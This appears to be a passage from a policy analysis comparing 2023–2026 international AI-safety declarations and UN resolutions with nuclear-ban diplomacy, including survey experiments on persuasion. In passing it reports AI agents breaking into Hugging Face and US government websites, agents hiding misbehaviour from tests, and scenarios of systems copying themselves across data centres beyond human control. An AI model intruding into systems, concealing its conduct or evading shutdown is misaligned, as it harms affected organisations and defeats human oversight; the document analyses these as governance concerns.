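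The first request is odd, because a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only governments could do that, and the leaders did not promise to. The third is the most ambitious, and goes beyond the better cybersecurity that the sentence about "serious risks" might lead a reader to expect. An institution that verifies what developers are doing would have to cover every developer that might build a dangerous system, which makes it closer to what people who fear extinction have asked for. The leaders therefore adopted part of the extinction argument's remedy without its reasoning. But "explore" is a weak verb, weaker than the "elaborate" that Russia accepted in Geneva two months later, and the leaders gave no forum, date or threshold.

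Accounts differ on what the institution would do at those thresholds. In the English text, it would convene states when a *technology* crosses one. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* ("Støre with an international AI initiative"; Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a news agency's Norwegian summary, in which the institution would summon *states* that cross the limits. The Norwegian version describes a much stronger body, more like a court than a conference.

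The leaders also did not ask companies to slow down, although several AI executives had just said that development should slow. Støre told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps people in control. Stubb saw three choices, competing, cooperating or slowing development, and preferred cooperating. When an interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he more or less conceded that it might not change much, and replied that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had. He said that a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research.

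Hardly any of those companies are based in the countries that signed. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories.

### The Paris Declaration

Britain, France and Japan joined the next text, which leaders and company heads signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The governments include Sierra Leone, which had complained in 2025 about the power of a few countries and companies.

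The signatories agreed to focus on dangerous misuse and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This is the clearest statement of the danger in any of the seven texts. It appears in a subordinate clause about technical standards, and the declaration opens with the economic and social progress AI could bring.

The companies promised governments more than they had before. They would disclose known risks and build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. These shutdown mechanisms are the closest thing so far to the pause button that China's ambassador wanted in 2023, but the companies would decide when to use them, and no Chinese company signed. Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. None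 of these promises has a deadline or a penalty for breaking it.

The idea of an international institution had faded. Signatories would follow standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", and would explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" in sharing information about incidents. In seven weeks, the leaders had become more specific about the danger but more modest in their plans for a common response. One reason may be that the signatories now included the people who would have to obey an institution.

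Two official copies of the declaration differ by an important word. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy, dated 10 November, adds "verification". Somebody may have restored or inserted the word overnight, or two versions may have been in circulation. The Canadian copy also lists four civil society signatories that the Dutch copy omits, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

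### The seven texts compared

| Text | Words about danger | Requests and promises | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | Study shared risks, write national policies, meet again | Joined | Joined |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Risks to development, rights and information; accidents | Share benefits, encourage testing, respect human rights | Proposed it | Accepted it without a vote |
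| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "New risks for humanity", unspecified | Create a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Accepted it | Accepted it |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Risks to information; mostly inclusion and sustainability | Widen access, avoid concentrated markets | Refused | Joined |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None; "security aspects" | Take note of voluntary schemes | Joined | Joined |
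| Call for Control, September 2026 | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore an institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Dangerous misuse; "loss of control" | Common evaluations, incident warnings, liability rules | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Specific requests may have deterred the two main AI powers more than strong wording did. The two texts in the table that neither country signed are also the only ones in which leaders explicitly asked for verification or independent testing of the most advanced models. Both countries accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, where they had to do almost nothing about it. The United States refused the Paris statement of 2025, which hardly mentioned danger, but American policy had changed by then, as President Trump had returned to office three weeks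 before the summit.

The wording is also a poor guide to what governments believed. Sixteen of the 20 countries behind the Call had endorsed the New Delhi text seven months earlier. Many of their leaders had probably been worried for some time and signed in New Delhi because it required nothing of them and the host wanted a long list of signatories, though they may instead have changed their minds after the summer's incidents.

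The sponsor also matters. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development. According to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov summed up its message as AI for all and for good. The Assembly had accepted a similar message without a vote in 2024, when the United States was the sponsor. The Russian draft passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the dispute as one about the UN's role. Russia probably lost votes because of both the war in Ukraine and the details of the draft, but promising benefits for everyone did not win over the countries that distrusted it.

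### AI in the armed forces

States discuss military AI in the First Committee, where they vote more often. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first general resolution on the subject in 2024. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour.

The 2025 version passed the First Committee by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Governments agreed to address "opportunities and challenges" from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives, and to hold a three-day exchange of views in 2026. This time the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against it. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation said the resolution might lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

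### AI in nuclear command

The other 2025 resolution, on AI in the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders to nuclear forces, is the only agreed UN text on AI in which governments raise human survival. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The preamble to *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) recalls that states agreed in 1978 to consider ways of preventing nuclear war so that "the survival of humankind is not endangered". The phrase comes from the document of that year's special session on disarmament and refers to nuclear weapons. The resolution presents AI as one more way a nuclear war might start, because a system could malfunction, invent false information or leave officials too little time to think. The sponsors called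 such results "serious and catastrophic outcomes".

The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that no AI system will initiate a decision to use them.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although several had already promised something similar. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and Britain had made comparable statements. The resolution's sponsors quoted both promises in the preamble.

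RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from a research school in Singapore, collects the reasons the governments gave.

- Russia, voting against, thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France, also against, objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command.
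- China abstained on similar grounds.
- Pakistan abstained because the text overlooked other links between AI and nuclear weapons, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose.

Israel and North Korea also voted against, and India abstained.

These reasons are compatible with the view that nuclear war would endanger humanity and that people should decide whether to start one, but the Assembly had asked for more than the earlier promises covered. Biden and Xi spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution applies to the whole command system, including the sensors and software that warn a president of incoming missiles. A government might want AI there because it could spot a false alarm faster than a tired officer. Mexico warned the committee against such reasoning, telling delegates to avoid "a narrative of the benefits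 of artificial intelligence for military purposes", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*.

Some campaigners wanted a stronger text. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* noted that the wording did not necessarily rule out putting AI into nuclear command systems. The sponsors had asked for human control of such AI rather than a ban on it, but still no nuclear-armed state voted for the text.

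### Red lines and the Manchester Compact

A wider appeal for AI "red lines" has not yet led to an agreement. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it in September 2025, in a speech at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people signed at its launch, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and staff of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce these limits. They listed engineered pandemics, mass disinformation and unemployment among the dangers, and warned that meaningful human control would become harder to keep. Like the governments, they did not mention extinction in the appeal.

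Its organisers offered examples, such as banning AI systems from copying themselves without permission or controlling nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a list. The capability thresholds in the Call for Control come closest, but crossing one would lead to a meeting, whereas a red line would ban the system.

Britain's proposal came later and is for a smaller forum, the G20. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. During its 2027 G20 presidency, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial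 use.

The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the G20, so a G20 compact would include the governments missing from the Call and the Paris Declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham will need the agreement of an American government that has rejected global control of AI. Human oversight and beneficial use should be easy to agree on, because governments have accepted similar phrases since 2023. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because they might let outsiders examine American and Chinese models.

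## Whether catastrophe arguments do better or worse with diplomats

Jonas Gahr Støre has sponsored diplomacy of both kinds, first the Oslo conference on nuclear weapons and then the Call for Control. The two efforts attracted rather different governments, but the difference in argument may not be the reason. A fair test would put two proposals to the same governments in the same forum, differing only in the argument, and nobody seems to have done that. The available evidence is a flawed comparison of signatures, some experiments on members of the public and a count of UN documents.

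### Who signed the Call for Control

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) ("President Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister") describes the Call's aim as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control. The table sorts the leaders who signed the Call at its launch by their countries' relation to the nuclear ban.

| Country and signatory | Relation to the TPNW | Vote on the TPNW, July 2017 |
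|---|---|---|
| Ireland (Micheál Martin) | Party | For |
| Kazakhstan (Kassym-Jomart Tokayev) | Party | For |
| South Africa (Cyril Ramaphosa) | Party | For |
| Australia (Anthony Albanese) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Canada (Mark Carney) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Denmark (Mette Frederiksen) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Estonia (Kristen Michal) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Finland (Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo) | Umbrella state since 2023 | Absent |
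| Germany (Friedrich Merz) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Iceland (Kristrún Frostadóttir) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Latvia (Edgars Rinkēvičs) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Netherlands (Rob Jetten) | Umbrella state | Against |
| Norway (Jonas Gahr Støre) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Spain (Pedro Sánchez) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Türkiye (Hakan Fidan) | Umbrella state | Absent |
| Bahrain (Abdullatif Al Zayani) | Other | For |
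| Kenya (William Ruto) | Other | For |
| Moldova (Maia Sandu) | Other | For |
| Singapore (Lawrence Wong) | Other | Abstained |
| United Arab Emirates (Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan) | Other | For |
| European Commission (Ursula von der Leyen) | Not a state | No vote |

Twelve of the 20 countries are umbrella states, three have joined the ban and five are in neither group. No country on the list has signed the ban without ratifying it. However, two more states signed or joined between late 2025 and November 2026, and one of those five could be among them.

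Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 umbrella states, of which 12 (36 per cent) signed the Call. Only 3 of the ban's 75 parties (4 per cent) signed it, and apparently none of its 26 other signatories did. No Latin American or Caribbean state signed, though most states in the Americas belong to the ban. Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, which did a great deal to bring the ban about, did not sign either. The Call had its strongest support in Europe, where the Monitor finds by far the most opposition to the ban.

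Twelve allied governments that reject the nuclear ban signed the AI appeal, while most of the states that support the ban did not. Only four of the twelve, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway, had signed the 2015 joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, so the humanitarian initiative never had most of these allies to lose. The other eight had refused even that mild text, which makes their signatures on the Call more interesting.

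### Other explanations for the list

The way the sponsors recruited supporters could account for much of the pattern. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Støre texted Carney and had a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." They describe the sponsors as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. Recruiting this way will favour countries whose leaders the sponsors already know. The presence of Bahrain, Kenya and Kazakhstan on the list shows that the invitations went further, but a missing country may not have been asked in time.

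A missing signature is also poor evidence of disagreement, because a leader with a rival plan has an obvious reason not to sign someone else's. Neither France's President Macron nor Britain's Andy Burnham signed the Call. Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney at about the same time, and Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement of his own, as Stanciuc reported.

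Allied governments were already over-represented in AI diplomacy. The statement on inclusive AI from the Paris summit of February 2025 is a useful comparison because it was also non-binding but contained hardly anything about danger. Of the 58 countries on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 27 are now umbrella states and 16 have now signed or joined the nuclear ban. With the same mix, the Call's 20 countries would have included about nine umbrella states and five or six from the ban's side, instead of twelve and three. The warning about control may explain these differences of two or three governments, but so could chance.

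The Call is also not binding, which helps explain why allies supported it. They also supported a nuclear text that committed them to equally little. In 2024, twelve umbrella states voted for the panel on the effects of nuclear war, by coincidence the same number as signed the Call.

Recent events probably helped. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 now list more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* compared the growing number of such appeals to experts "screaming into the void". A year after the *Global Call*, when AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the signatories of the Call, a separate appeal, were serving leaders. The two appeals had different sponsors, so the contrast is only weak evidence that events helped.

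France makes a better comparison because Macron was president throughout. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the French summit of 2025 as an unexpected turn away from frontier risk, yet in November 2026 France hosted the Paris Declaration, which includes a clause on loss of control. Between the two meetings, some evidence for the forecast had emerged. American policy had also moved further from international rules, which may have given Macron a political reason to take the opposite side.

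Finally, none of the 20 countries had to give up a weapon or anything else it owned. This may be the most important difference, because governments seem to find a warning more convincing when it is about someone else's technology. Britain and France, which both have nuclear arsenals, voted in 2024 against even a study of nuclear war. Two years later they signed a declaration on loss of control, but most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Estonia, Finland and Latvia left the Mine Ban Treaty because they wanted mines, and then signed the Call.

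### States with neither the weapons nor the companies

The humanitarian argument has a better record with these states, which supplied nearly all of the majority for the nuclear ban. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classes 71 per cent of all states as supporters, including all 54 in Africa. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries on the Call. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) portrays governments of the Global South as spectators while companies and the US government decide.

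There is little sign, however, that talk of catastrophe puts these governments off. At their review conference in December 2026, members of the nuclear ban treaty called nuclear weapons an existential threat. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* lists Chile and Indonesia, both members of the treaty, among the signatories of the Seoul ministers' 2024 text, which described AI models that might evade human oversight.

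These states have objected to the distribution of power. The nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) applies the same rule to all its members. An institution that acts when AI reaches certain capabilities would deal mainly with a few countries, and Ghana's foreign ministry, for example, might reasonably ask what its role would be. The Call's sponsors seem to have expected this question, since they asked for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. But nobody has yet offered these states an AI treaty as concrete and equal as the TPNW, so their response to the catastrophe argument is largely untested.

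Small countries may have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. Aguirre wants every country to bar from its market any AI company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Jamaica could refuse to let an unsafe AI service operate there, and if forty or fifty countries applied the same test, the company would lose significant revenue. Jamaica's refusal to host Russian missiles, by contrast, would not deprive Russia of anything. Small countries that barred AI companies would lose access to useful technology, and several have complained at the UN that they already have too little access.

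### Allied governments

Governments allied with the United States weigh warnings of catastrophe against their reliance on American protection. The humanitarian argument brought many of them to conferences but failed when the request affected NATO. On AI, the same governments have been willing to sign a text that Washington disliked, a small act of independence with no legal consequences.

Zeff and colleagues help explain why it was possible. The leaders and aides they interviewed saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that was driving its stock gains and economic growth. An ally can disagree with Washington about those risks without questioning the American promise to defend it, whereas the nuclear ban directly affected that promise.

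That freedom may not last if NATO's planning comes to rely on American AI models, because a Dutch or Norwegian government that wanted binding limits on those models would then face the same choice it faced over nuclear weapons. Some of this is already visible in the autonomous weapons talks, where several allies supported negotiations in New York and then resisted binding rules in Geneva. A stricter AI text, with inspectors and a duty to stop training at some threshold, would show whether the twelve umbrella states accepted the argument or agreed only because little was required of them.

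### The leading powers

Neither the humanitarian nor the catastrophe argument has persuaded a leading power to accept a multilateral limit on a technology it considered decisive. The catastrophe argument has influenced some of these powers' leaders, but they have preferred to deal with each other directly. Reagan and Gorbachev did so over nuclear weapons, and the United States and China are now doing so, on a much smaller scale, over AI incidents.

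The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States sees no need for global controls on AI, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking this position, because nobody can test it as long as the United States refuses.

Incidents did reach the American government directly. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and of the commission that regulates the stock market. Three days later President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen, who is a sharp critic of the deal but specific about its terms, says it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone. The administration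 had evidently accepted that something needed doing, but it chose a remedy that required very little of the companies and gave foreign governments no say.

Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he had heard from the American president that "the only thing that matters" was beating China. This is close to what Sears's theory of great-power rivalry predicts. It also means further evidence of danger may have little effect unless it changes what Washington expects Beijing to do.

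### Experiments on public opinion

Governments that opposed the nuclear ban mostly criticized the treaty rather than disputing the suffering nuclear weapons cause. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested such criticism in a survey experiment with Americans. Respondents saw either negative messages from the government or group cues, which tell people where others stand. Both could increase opposition to the ban. Official criticisms about security and existing institutions were the most effective, but none of the messages had much effect on people's underlying opposition to nuclear weapons.

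Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reworked the study in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* to test how robust its effects were. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons replied in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, restating their main result that a majority of Americans want nuclear weapons eliminated but that opposing cues can significantly weaken their support for this treaty.

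The result resembles the behaviour of allied governments, which kept deploring the weapons while voting against the ban. It also suggests a weakness in the humanitarian strategy. More evidence about burns reinforces what most people already believe, but opponents question whether the treaty is safe and useful, which medical evidence does not address.

The same three researchers ran a similar experiment in Japan, published in 2020 as *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Of 1,333 respondents, about 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the ban, 17.7 per cent were opposed and 7.3 per cent were undecided. Arguments against joining and pressure from other people's opinions could reduce support, but a majority still favoured joining. Japan's government has stayed out, so even in the country with the most experience of nuclear suffering,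 majority support has not been enough to change an umbrella state's policy.

In January 2023 Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested a message closer to the catastrophe argument in a survey of 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. Everyone read fictional news reports in which Russia attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Half of them also saw graphics about nuclear winter, based on a recent study of the famine that would follow a nuclear war. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower among Americans who saw the graphics than among those who did not, and 13 per cent lower among Britons.

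These are probably proportional reductions. Fewer than one person in five supported retaliation, so a fall of 16 per cent would be about three percentage points, a modest effect from a few pictures. Ingram also found that very few people had heard much about nuclear winter recently, so information about it could make a difference. But he asked about *using* nuclear weapons, and a person can oppose retaliation after an attack while wanting to keep the weapons to prevent one. A defender of deterrence might even worry about the result, since a threat works less well if the public would not support carrying it out.

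The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi examined the complaint that warnings of extinction from AI distract people from its present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports their three preregistered experiments, in which a total of 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

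That is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people can only worry about so much at once. But diplomats also have limited time. A small mission in New York may have one official covering every technology negotiation, and if Britain or France calls a meeting on loss of control, that official cannot spend the same afternoon on access to computing power. Sierra Leone's objection at the Security Council was partly of this kind, and it cannot be refuted with a survey of individuals.

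None of these experiments showed one group a message about suffering and another a message about extinction, then asked both groups about the same treaty. They therefore provide little evidence about which argument is more persuasive.

### Whether officials respond like the public

A good presentation can probably influence diplomats. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of treatment effects from experiments on both political elites and ordinary people. He concluded that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Officials might still react less than survey respondents to a graphic about famine, because they know more and have heard most of the arguments before.

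The greater difficulty is that diplomats, unlike survey respondents, deliver instructions rather than their own views, as the Russian delegation reportedly did in Geneva. To affect policy, an argument has to reach the ministries that write those instructions, including defence ministries, whose officials seldom attend humanitarian conferences. It must then outweigh considerations that no experiment includes, such as an American request or a threatened loss of military cooperation.

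No published experiment seems to have tested the humanitarian and extinction arguments on diplomats. The best substitutes are interviews, such as those in Egeland's study of Norway and in Ritchie and Egeland's work on the nuclear ban, but these focus on people who organised the effort. Researchers could learn more by interviewing foreign ministry officials from a dozen countries that signed the 2015 joint statement and then voted different ways on the ban, and by asking to see the ministries' internal advice. Several of these countries have freedom of information laws that could help researchers obtain it.

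For a 2020 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks to humanity. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war. Other individual risks, and existential risk as a general category, hardly appeared. They concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to existential risks and suggested that its members create a forum for the subject.

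Their count shows how unfamiliar most extinction arguments were to UN diplomats before the AI debates began. Zeng and Bengio had few precedents to cite except nuclear ones, which may be one reason so many speakers compare AI with the bomb. But frequent mention doesn't mean an argument persuades. Nuclear war dominates the list, yet governments have repeated that warning for decades without disarming. A new search would find far more about AI, though some mentions would use "existential" loosely.

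### A stake for the owners, and a reason to race

The catastrophe argument is attractive mainly because it counts the countries that own the technology among the possible victims. Humanitarian speakers ask American or Russian officials to care about people in other countries, or about their own citizens in a war the officials expect deterrence to prevent. But loss of control over AI could begin in a company's own test, without an enemy, and might affect American systems first. Even a selfish government therefore has a reason to want safeguards, and some reason to want its rival to have them too.

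Governments that recognise a shared danger may still not cooperate, because they can also use the danger to justify racing. Suppose American officials believe that their companies have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a very powerful system, and that Chinese companies have a 15 per cent chance. They may conclude that everyone would be safer if America won the race. But haste could raise the American risk to 15 per cent, which would remove the advantage. China could also build its own system later, even if it lost the race, and the world would then face both risks. Even if the American risk stayed at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 19 per cent, assuming the two risks are independent.

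The effect of a catastrophe argument therefore depends largely on which catastrophe the speaker describes. Warning a government that an enemy will use AI to dominate the world gives it a strong reason to build the AI first. It has less reason to race if it hears that nobody can control such a system, provided it believes this applies to its own engineers. Bengio gave both kinds of warning to the Security Council in one speech, listing concentration of power next to loss of control. Both may be right, but a government in a race can choose to heed only the warning that supports racing.

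The argument can also support a monopoly, as several governments feared in the Security Council debates. Carney now proposes a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. Such a body could become an exclusive group like the five nuclear-weapon states, depending on who sat on it and whether its inspectors could enter American laboratories as easily as Kenyan ones.

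The humanitarian argument is much harder to use to justify an arms race or to restrict weapons to a few countries. Nobody can plausibly say that the suffering of burn victims is a reason to build more bombs quickly, or that only five countries should be allowed to cause it. Deterrence comes close to the first claim, but it needs a separate theory about how threats prevent wars. But the humanitarian argument also gives states that have the weapons no new self-interested reason to listen.

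### Victims, probabilities and law

Catastrophe arguments lack the injured people and the short causal chain that Keck and Sikkink found most effective. Incidents can partly make up for this. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim, a timeline and a company that admitted responsibility, but the victim was another technology company and nobody was hurt. A diplomat who watched Tun Channareth speak about losing his legs would probably be less moved by the break-in's 17,600 log entries.

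An AI incident can also reassure people, like the near-accidents with nuclear weapons. AI companies can say that they detected their agents' misbehaviour, published it and corrected the tests. This reply is weaker if the company missed the misbehaviour or the agents hid it. It would fail completely after an accident that killed many people, but waiting for one is dangerous if the worst accident might be irreversible.

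There is no agreed estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a sceptical delegate can ask for one whenever a remedy looks expensive. Humanitarian speakers avoided the same problem with nuclear war for a while by asking whether hospitals could cope. People worried about AI could similarly ask whether any government could stop a system that was copying itself across foreign data centres, who would have the authority to order a shutdown, and how long it would take. Officials could test the answers in an exercise without first agreeing on the chance of extinction.

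Humanitarian law gives campaigners existing duties to cite, but it also lets opponents reply that the existing law is enough, as Russia and the United States did about autonomous weapons. Governments cannot easily say the same about loss of control of AI in peacetime, because so little international law applies to it. Advocates of AI controls therefore have to persuade governments to write entirely new rules, but they do not first have to prove that the old ones have failed.
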